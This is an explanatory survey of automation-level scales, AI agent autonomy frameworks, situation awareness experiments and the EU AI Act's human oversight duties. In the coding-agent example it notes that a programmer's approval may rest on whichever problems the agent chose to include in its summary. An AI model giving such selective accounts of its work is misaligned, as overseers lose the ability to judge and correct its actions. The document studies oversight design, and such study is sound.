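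Engineers in other fields have drawn up similar scales. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) describes a six-level scale for spacecraft, from "manual" to "autonomous thinking spacecraft".

### Levels for AI agents

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", on how to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They graded AI systems by how well the systems perform and how many kinds of task they can do. They also set out a separate scale of autonomy, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to agent. They argued that greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, though people may still prefer a lower one. Lassiter and Bent (2026) include the autonomy scale in their survey in *Defining AI Agents*.

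Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separated autonomy from ability more firmly. They treat autonomy as the developers' choice, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. They name their five levels after the user's role and illustrate them with one agent and one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

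| Level and user's role | How the report gets written | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and searches, and the agent summarises documents on request | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2. Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part | Either can pass control to the other |
| 3. Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks the user what to explore further | Ways to give detailed feedback |
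| 4. Approver | The agent works alone but stops for passwords and to confirm the format | Approval of important actions |
| 5. Observer | The agent writes the whole report, and the user can read its activity log | An emergency off switch |

The same word can have opposite meanings in the two schemes. The "consultant" is the AI system in "Levels of AGI" and the human user in this table, so saying only that an agent works at consultant level leaves it unclear who is advising whom.

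*OS-MAP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, sorts 416 tasks in 15 applications into five levels modelled on SAE's. A high level there means that an agent can cope with harder conditions on its own, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scheme it means that a developer has let the agent proceed without the user. A company could reasonably want an agent with that ability and still forbid it to proceed without the user.

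Some organisations now use the user roles to manage risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them and requires stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues proposed that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate and renew the certificate if the agent's tools or surroundings change. An examiner would first run the agent without a user, then gradually add human involvement until the agent passed a set share of the tasks. This test mixes ability with autonomy, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate. An agent that never asks for help but needs it to pass most tasks would be rated at a low level of autonomy, even though its developer has given it complete freedom.

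### A coding agent on both scales

Devin, an AI agent from the company Cognition, writes and repairs software. Feng and colleagues placed it at level 4, with the user as approver, on the basis of what Cognition had released by June 2025. Suppose a shop asks such an agent to find out why its website charges some customers tax twice. The agent searches the program, edits it, runs tests and writes a summary, then waits for a programmer to approve the change before it goes live. On the 1978 scale, each of these decisions has its own level:

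| Decision | Level in 1978 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which files to edit | 8 | The agent edits them, and the programmer can look up the edits |
| Which tests to run | 8 | The agent runs them, and the results are in the log |
| Which problems to mention in the summary | 9 | The programmer hears only of those the agent includes |
| Whether to put the change on the live website | 5 | The agent waits for approval |

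The ten-level scale shows details that the label "approver" omits, especially the agent's summary. The programmer formally controls the last decision but may base it on what the agent chose to report. The same problem arose at level 3, when the computer left the handle off its list.

The 1978 scale does not show how the risk of a mistake accumulates over many decisions. If the agent makes 200 choices and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. The programmer's single approval has to cover all 200 choices. Sheridan and Verplank also assumed that someone knew in advance which decision was being divided between human and computer, whereas a coding agent works out many of its steps as it goes. A designer can set a level for unforeseen decisions only through a general rule, such as requiring the agent to ask before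 any change to the live website.

The user roles suit a long task better, because they describe the whole working relationship. But they indicate little about how much damage the agent could do. A user may approve important actions both for an agent that can edit only a copy of the website and for one that can delete the customer database. Feng and colleagues deliberately leave an agent's tools out of their scale and treat them separately, under the term "agency".

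Cihon and colleagues rated impact and oversight separately in one assessment, based on the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making AI agents. Impact covers what an agent can do and where, while oversight covers how people direct and monitor it. An AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never. They gave seven of the ten applications the human-involvement rating for agents that never consult the user.

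Even that setting does not reliably rank agents by autonomy. Cihon and colleagues asked whether an agent that seeks approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and concluded that the answer may depend on the actions. For the shop's agent, one question before it changes the live website is probably more useful than a hundred about which file to open.

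## Situation awareness and the experiments on taking over from automation

A company that chooses a level of automation also determines, usually unintentionally, how much the operator will know when the automation stops. In the 1980s researchers began to measure this knowledge in pilots, which they called situation awareness. In the 1990s they used the measurements to compare levels of automation, and they still disagree about the results.

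### From fighter pilots to a definition

The term "situation awareness" came from military pilots, who used it to mean keeping track of their own aircraft, the enemy's aircraft, and what each was about to do. Writers on air combat trace the idea to Oswald Boelcke, a German pilot of the First World War who saw the value of noticing the enemy first. By the 1980s, radar and onboard computers gave fighter pilots more data than they could take in, and manufacturers wanted to know whether new displays helped. In 1988 Mica Endsley, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop, published a three-part definition of situation awareness and a way to measure it.

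In a 1995 special issue of *Human Factors* on situation awareness, Endsley argued in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* that attention and working memory limit how much of a situation a person can grasp. Experience eases these limits, because a pilot with a good mental model of the aircraft can recognise a familiar pattern from a few readings. In *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2008) credited her with pulling together a decade of earlier research, and found that others had since applied the idea to training, design and the analysis of errors.

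Two accidents from earlier sections show what each part of her definition would have required:

| Part | Flight 401, half a minute before impact | Three Mile Island, six minutes in |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | The altimeter shows 900 feet and is falling | The water is near 580°F and the pressure is below 1,300 pounds per square inch |
| Understanding | The autopilot is no longer holding 2,000 feet | The water is boiling, so a full pressuriser does not mean a full reactor |
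| Projecting | The aircraft will hit the ground in about half a minute | The core will boil dry if the leak continues |

The crew of Flight 401 failed at the first part, noticing what was happening, so a louder chime might have saved the aircraft. The operators at Three Mile Island failed at the second because they did not understand what their readings meant, and another alarm would not have helped them do so.

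*A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) explains that Endsley treated situation awareness as a state of knowledge, distinct from both the process of acquiring that knowledge and the decision that follows. A pilot may know exactly where the ground is and still choose the wrong manoeuvre, or have no idea where it is and still avoid an accident.

### Freezing the simulator

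Endsley called her method the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. It works like this:

1. Researchers ask experienced operators what they are trying to achieve and what they need to know to do it, and turn the answers into questions covering all three parts of the definition.
2. A participant does the job in a simulator without knowing when it will stop.
3. At a random moment the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the screens.
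4. The participant answers a random selection of the questions from memory. An air traffic controller might have to give an aircraft's height, say whether it is following its clearance and name the next two aircraft that will come too close.
5. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's own record. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a margin set in advance, such as 300 feet.
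6. The simulation resumes. After many freezes, the researchers compare the share of correct answers under each design.

Stopping a task to measure situation awareness could change how people perform it. Endsley tested this in two studies, reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, and found no sign that the interruptions disturbed normal performance. Pilots in simulated air combat could still answer questions about the situation five or six minutes after a freeze, and they fought about as well with up to three freezes as with none.

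The method needs a lot of data. Suppose people answer a question about altitude correctly 12 times out of 20 with one display and 16 times out of 20 with another. If the displays were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in five.

A deeper objection is that SAGAT tests memory. A pilot who can find the altitude in half a second has little reason to remember it, and arguably knows the situation well enough. Francis Durso and colleagues therefore developed a method that leaves the displays on and times how long people take to answer questions. This method suits a pilot who has working instruments and time to look at them, but SAGAT seems to measure better what a person has in mind at the moment of taking over.

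Researchers can also ask people how aware they feel, which is easy but unreliable because people cannot report what they failed to notice. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, yet recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving.

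### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

Around 1980, Wickens and Kessel had people either steer a moving marker by hand or watch an autopilot steer it, then changed how the marker responded. The people steering noticed the change sooner, partly because they could feel it through the control. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris asked whether something similar happens when a computer takes over not a manual task but a decision, where there is no control to feel.

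Their participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, helped them to different extents:

| Condition | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing the system's recommendation |
| Consensual | The system, if the person agreed |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person vetoed its choice |
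| Full automation | The system alone |

The expert system then broke down, and participants had to make the remaining decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris timed these decisions and used questions to measure participants' situation awareness. People who had worked under full automation decided more slowly after the failure than people who had worked by hand throughout, and had lower situation awareness. Both effects were smaller when the person had been kept involved in the decisions.

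People who used the automation could report the basic facts about as well as the manual group, but they understood less well what the facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris had considered several causes of the out-of-the-loop problem, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people receive. If participants had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the facts too. The best remaining explanation was that they had taken in the information passively, without using it to work anything out. A 1978 memory experiment by Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf supports this explanation, because people remembered words they had produced themselves better than words they had only read.

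Bainbridge had seen the same thing in her furnace operators, who built their picture of the process by controlling it. Endsley and Kiris also compared levels of automation and separately measured what people knew. Their result applies more narrowly than its fame suggests. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and then understanding its state. Endsley and Kiris mainly tested the second, because their expert system broke down completely. The autopilot on Flight 401 failed quietly, and the crew never got as far as making a decision. A driver choosing a route can also take a few extra seconds without much harm, but a pilot close to the ground cannot.

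### Which part of the task the computer does

Endsley and David Kaber then split the work into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Giving each function to the person, the computer or both produced ten levels, which *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* set out in 1997. The person and computer share the monitoring at levels 2 to 9. This list differs from Sheridan and Verplank's, which divided up a single decision.

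| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
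| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students tried these levels in a task that resembled a video game. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. Participants earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each person completed four ten-minute trials. In two trials, participants had to take over from the automation three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times to ask SAGAT questions.

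The results, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), depended on which function the computer performed:

| What the computer did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Implemented the choice | Much better performance in normal running, but worse recovery when the automation failed |
| Generated options together with the person | Worse performance than when either did it alone |
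| Selected the option | Lower workload and higher awareness, with only slightly better performance |

Generating options jointly with the computer probably gave people in a hurry one more thing to read. The result in the bottom row is more surprising because it seems to contradict Endsley and Kiris. In the navigation task, people understood less when the computer decided, but in the game they knew more. This is probably because the game's pace left people with more boxes than they could handle, so having the computer choose the next one freed them to look at the rest of the screen. Endsley later argued that automation can raise awareness this way at first, but that the benefit disappears once other tasks take up the spare attention. Operators usually have other tasks, and employers often automate so that operators can take on more.

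The game has weaknesses as a test of taking over from automation. After the first handover, participants knew that more would follow. Endsley and Kaber also measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so they could not check directly whether participants who knew more at the moment of failure recovered faster.

### Circular explanations and folk models

Some critics doubted that situation awareness could explain anything. In the 1995 special issue, John Flach raised the best-known objection, that such explanations can be circular. An investigator may say that a crew flew into the ground because they had lost situation awareness, when the only evidence of the loss is that they flew into the ground. Flach accepted the term as a name for a problem but warned against treating it as the cause.

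In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called situation awareness and complacency folk models, meaning everyday labels that sound like explanations because everyone recognises the experience. They argued that such labels replace one broad term with another, whereas a scientific explanation would break the problem into measurable parts. The labels are also hard to disprove, since an investigator can find lost awareness in almost any accident.

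Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in a 2008 reply that an operator's situation awareness can be judged right or wrong, because researchers can compare what the operator believes with the true state of the system. They distinguished it from performance, since people can understand a situation and still respond badly. They also cited many experiments in which awareness, workload and trust changed as the theories had predicted, although the data could have contradicted those predictions.

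The reply is convincing for experiments that measure awareness before the outcome. In a SAGAT trial, a participant answers a question about altitude, and researchers check the answer against the simulator's record, whatever happens to the aircraft later. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that awareness and task performance were moderately related. This is also evidence against circularity, because the link would be nearly perfect if awareness were only another word for performance.

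Flach's objection applies more strongly to accident investigations. In 2024 Endsley reviewed the 26 aviation accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected, and judged that 58 per cent involved out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. Unlike in a simulator experiment, nobody could pause these flights to question the pilots. An analyst can sometimes find independent evidence of what the crew knew, such as the first officer of Flight 401 asking whether the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet. Without such evidence, "lost situation awareness" may mean only that the crew did not know what the analyst knows now.

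In 2006, Neville Stanton and colleagues made a different criticism, arguing that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment, so no one person necessarily needs the full picture. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* gives the example of an airliner coming in to land, where the equipment works out much of what the flaps require and the pilot needs to know only when to move the lever. This account describes a working cockpit well, but it is less reassuring during a takeover, when the person suddenly needs information that the failed equipment was holding.

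### The trade-off in 18 experiments

By the 2000s, many researchers expected more automation to improve routine work but make failures worse. Wickens and colleagues named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, which Wickens's *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* describes as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls."

The trade-off matters to a designer because more expensive failures can cancel out the gains from automation. Suppose a higher level of automation saves a plant $100 an hour but makes each failure $1 million more expensive. The change pays only if the automation fails less than once in 10,000 hours. If failures cost less or the savings were larger, the plant could tolerate more frequent failures.

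In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes in a usable form, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, which ranges from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. For example, four conditions make six pairs. If five pairs run in the predicted direction and one runs the other way, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

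| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation stopped | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, although the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Individual experiments varied, with awareness falling in five, showing no effect in four and rising in two. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had a score of −0.84 for both awareness and recovery.

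Onnasch and colleagues also found that the drawbacks of automation seemed to increase sharply between the second and third stages of the four-stage model, where automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments compared automation that stopped at analysis with automation that also chose the action. In those six, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people cope much worse with a failure once they have stopped choosing actions for themselves. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over matters. They also rejected the rule that medium levels are best, because every increase in automation seemed to have some drawback.

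That boundary is plausible and fits the idea that people learn from making choices. But the evidence for the figure of −0.90 is limited, because only two of the six experiments tested what happened when people had to return to manual control. Both came from Manzey's own laboratory, where participants looked after a simulated spacecraft life-support system.

The awareness figure has a different problem, the circularity Flach described. Onnasch and colleagues counted SAGAT scores as measures of awareness, but they also counted errors such as following wrong advice, on the grounds that someone who understood the situation would not have made them. Part of the evidence that automation lowers awareness is therefore only evidence that people made mistakes.

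The ranking was not always as clear as they believed, either. They wrote that none of the 18 experiments compared a condition with more automation at an early stage to one with more at a later stage, but Endsley and Kaber's experiment did. Compared with level 3, level 4 has the computer help generate options but gives part of the implementation back to the person, so neither level is clearly more automated.

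None of this reverses the general finding that automation helps routine work and tends to hurt recovery. But tau uses only rankings, so a designer can't tell from it how large either effect is. For the plant in the example above, the designer would also need the actual amounts, $100 and $1 million.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the experiments had used anyone else. Two tested military personnel on tasks outside or only partly within their expertise, one tested air traffic controllers, and one airline pilots. These four experiments gave little support to the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that the model might predict performance on a task that a student can learn in a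 few hours and still be useless for a power station.

Critics of levels of automation also had practical evidence. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines wrote policies around a strict ladder of automation levels, then dropped those policies because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations. At a drilling engineers' workshop in 2014, a software architect asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

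Their own data came from full-scale simulators, which reproduce a control room and the behaviour of the plant behind it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four older experiments:

| Experiment | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1998, six scenarios that experts had sorted by level of automation | Calculations from the plant's equipment could justify almost any ordering of the scenarios |
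| 2002, automated procedures in a French simulator | Routine work became more efficient, with no effect on failures, awareness or workload |
| 2002, automated procedures at Halden in Norway | Awareness rose with more automation, with no effect on task performance or workload |
| 2009, a computer that took a reactor from a cold start to half power | Reviewers found 17 probable out-of-the-loop episodes, but not the expected decline in performance |

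The French experiment was a weak test because most of its participants were engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the computer's procedures. The Halden experiment was a better test. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) uses it as the main evidence against the lumberjack effect.

Eight crews of three licensed operators worked through procedures for testing a plant's pressure relief system. They did this once by hand and three times with a computer, at increasing levels of automation. In each scenario a valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. If the lumberjack effect applied, the crews should have handled the valve worst and known least about the plant when the computer did the most. They handled it about equally well at every level, and their situation awareness scores rose with automation.

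### Whether the nuclear experiment was a proper test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the trade-off, replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They agreed that the field needed more experiments with trained operators, but raised five objections to this one.

Their main objection was that the simulator study did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what people do when the automation breaks or gives bad advice. In the simulator the valve broke, while the computer that guided the crews kept working. A more automated guide that works properly might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve.

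They also objected to how awareness was measured. After each scenario, the operators judged which of eight plant readings had been important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added in 2024 that operators may have worked out by the end of a scenario what they had missed during it.

The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty, and poorer cooperation with the computer, when it did more of the work. These differences were statistically clearer than the rise in awareness, which only just reached the usual threshold for significance. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these self-ratings too little weight. The ratings deserve some weight because they came from licensed professionals, although the drivers at Macquarie University show how badly people can judge their own readiness.

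The remaining objections were that eight crews were too few and that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show one side of a trade-off. The first objection is serious, because with eight crews a simple comparison of two levels of automation has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. An effect half that size could matter a great deal in a power station, and the experiment would usually miss it. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that finding no difference is still informative, and that they suspected the effect was trivially small outside the laboratory.

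The earlier experiments they relied on have the same weakness. According to Endsley, one of the two military studies had six participants and the other had three at each level of automation. In both, the results were in the direction of the lumberjack effect but were not statistically significant. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, suggested reanalysing such data with Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that there is no effect from a lack of evidence.

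The Halden experiment shows that more automation need not make a crew worse at handling a fault in the plant, which is useful to control room designers. But Wickens and colleagues are right that it does not refute the lumberjack effect. It does not show how those crews would have managed if the computer had given them a wrong instruction, such as to open the wrong valve.

### What counts as a failure, and later results

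Endsley agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning on one point, that a stuck valve was a fair example of the failures that operators of automated systems face. Skraaning and Jamieson developed the argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation events to show that researchers had defined failure too narrowly. In most experiments the automation stops or misses something for no reason that the participant could discover, whereas in real accidents it often works as designed on bad information. At Amsterdam in 2009, a Boeing 737's automatic throttle cut the power while the crew still needed it, because a faulty altimeter showed the aircraft as almost on the runway.

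Fifteen commentaries followed. In one of them, Dina Kanaan and Birsen Donmez sorted 93 failures from experiments on automated driving and found only two studies that used a failure of this wider kind. None of the commentators defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic. Both sides of the dispute have reason to worry, because an experiment in which the automation suddenly switches off measures how people take over after an obvious failure and gives little evidence of whether they would notice a subtle one.

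Newer experiments have not settled how automation affects situation awareness. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. With the most automated procedures, operators performed well and had less mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. The Halden experiment found the opposite on a similar task. Differences in how awareness was measured may explain the conflict as much as differences in the procedures.

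Some researchers now vary the level of automation during the work instead of choosing one level. Adaptive automation takes over tasks when a person is overloaded and hands them back later. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Adaptive automation also creates more handovers, so people have to know which tasks are theirs at any moment.

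Wickens recommends three remedies for the out-of-the-loop problem. Designers can lower the degree of automation, though this gives up some of its benefits. They can let people experience a failure in training, so that a real one is not their first. Or they can make the automation easier to follow by displaying the data it uses, the reasons for its advice or how confident it is. He and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of this last approach, of which 12 found that it reduced the harm from failures and none found that it increased the harm. Endsley suggested that something similar may have helped the crews at Halden. If the screen let them follow each step of the procedure, they may never have been far out of the loop.

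## The human oversight rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act legally requires some measures similar to Wickens's remedies, which designers had been free to ignore. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices and lifts. Others perform tasks listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, assessing credit or examining asylum claims. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

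The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify steps for the deployer to take, or both. The deployer's own duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Most of the clauses resemble something that human factors researchers had already found:

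| Clause | Requirement | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally | Airline pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the autopilot's modes and often lost track of them |
| 14(4)(b) | They can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message |
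| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | The crew at Three Mile Island took a full pressuriser to mean a full reactor |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Bainbridge doubted that operators could check decisions a computer makes better than they do |
| 14(4)(e) | They can step in, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Bainbridge recommended shutdown only where stopping is simple and inexpensive |
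| 14(5) | For some biometric systems, two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Pilots check each other's work |
| 26(2) | Deployers choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Operators lose skills they do not practise |

Article 14 does not prescribe a level of automation. Because it provides for a person to reverse an output, it can allow a system that acts first and reports afterwards (level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), provided that someone can undo the action. A level 10 system, which acts without regard to human input, could not comply.

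The two-person check covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a watch list. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25, but if they follow the machine and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at one in five. Around 2000, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation bias errors as people working alone, so it matters that the reviewers must check separately. EU or national law can waive the second reviewer in policing, migration, border control and asylum if requiring one would be disproportionate, although people can lose their freedom through mistakes in these areas.

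Under Article 26, deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Gan and Gan point out that neither article explains how overseers are to stay competent when AI does the routine work. They cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy (a bowel examination), which found that after clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain some of the fall. Still, Article 26 sets no minimum comparable to the number of shifts a reactor operator must work each quarter.

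### Where the wording came from

The Act's clearest link to human factors research is the term "automation bias", which Mosier and Skitka introduced in their work on pilots in the 1990s. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, already contained the term. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why the Commission included it. They quote a European Parliament opinion that mentions experiments in which people let AI go beyond its intended supporting role and missed chances to refine their own skills. This resembles Bainbridge's argument, but the passage does not identify the experiments, and lawmakers left this explanation out of the final Act. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law had named a cognitive bias.

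For the other clauses, the record mostly shows a resemblance to human factors research. During the Commission's 2020 consultation, the American research group AI Now urged it to draw on safety standards from aerospace and nuclear engineering, arguing that ordinary product safety rules were not enough for AI in critical infrastructure. The Act still largely follows the product safety model. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment lists its evidence as consultation replies, texts from EU institutions, work by international organisations and "secondary literature", which is too general to show whether human factors studies influenced the clauses. The stop button could just as easily have come from EU machinery law, which has long required emergency stops.

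Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields. In aviation, the person prevents harm, while in debates about autonomous weapons, the person authorises serious actions. Article 14 includes both roles, since overseers monitor for anomalies and the two reviewers authorise action on a biometric match. This history is plausible, but it is not evidence of what the drafters read.

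### Whether awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that measures under the automation bias clause have to make the bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They reject the literal reading, which requires only that overseers can stay aware of the problem and might lead a provider to think an on-screen warning is enough.

A warning probably would not achieve that. Gan and Gan cite Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review for the finding that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias. Letting people see the system fail during training, as Bahner's team did, probably works better. Workload and staffing also affect how carefully people check, but the deployer controls these, and the clause is addressed to the provider.

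The clause is also hard to enforce. A single wrong approval does not prove automation bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine how the deployer organised the oversight, using evidence such as the times in the logs. A log showing 60 approvals in four minutes would be good evidence that the overseer had not considered the recommendations.

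Pushing people to distrust a system can also lead to more errors. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 cases right. An overseer who always follows it makes five errors, while one who corrects three of its mistakes but also rejects ten correct answers makes twelve. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted such errors in order to keep humans in charge of decisions. But some of the harm falls on the people the decisions concern, such as a patient whose doctor dismisses a correct diagnosis.

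### Lessons from cars, cockpits and missile crews

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) take a broader view than Article 14's clause. Their brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, argues that automation bias can arise from the user, the design or the organisation, and illustrates each with a case.

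Tesla's Autopilot is the case about users. The US road safety agency examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software to give drivers more prominent alerts. The update came with no training, and the agency opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand about a system.

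On design, they compare Airbus and Boeing and conclude that different approaches to automation carry different risks. They advise manufacturers to keep to one approach and to tell existing users clearly about any departure from it, which Boeing failed to do with the 737 MAX.

Their last case compares how the US Army ran its Patriot missile system with how the US Navy ran Aegis, a combat system for warships. They describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. Either bias can lead to deaths. In 2003 Patriot crews in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

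These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. The Army and Navy also had different missions and equipment, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their policies. The brief is most useful for its attention to organisations, which Article 26(2) covers in one sentence.

### When the duties apply

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The original date for systems on the Annex III list was 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 a few days before they were due to start:

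| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems on the Annex III list, such as those for hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

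Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, although much of the relevant research came from aviation. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. The Omnibus put machinery under a similar arrangement.

A European standard for human oversight is still a draft, but its table of contents, given in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by the German standards institute DIN, is more specific than the law. The draft has sections on how quickly a person must react, what to do when real-time intervention is not technically feasible, how to deal with overload, and how to test for automation bias. DIN says public comment closed on 7 October 2026. Companies may use the finished standards to demonstrate compliance, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union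 confederation. A draft international standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, dates from November 2025. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles.

### What an overseer of a hiring system would need

Suppose a company receives 300 job applications a day, and an AI system rejects 240 of them. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each rejected application would need 12 hours to check them all. Checking a random sample of 40 takes two hours. If 12 of the day's rejections are wrong, the sample will include at least one of them on about nine days in ten, though the recruiter still has to recognise the mistake. The company therefore has to set aside two hours a day for checking, which reduces the time it saves by using the system.

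To understand the system's limits, the recruiter needs to know where it performs badly, perhaps on applicants with foreign degrees or career breaks. To interpret a score of 62, the recruiter needs to know whether it predicts job performance or only measures similarity to past employees. The recruiter should also judge each sampled application before seeing its score because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer first.

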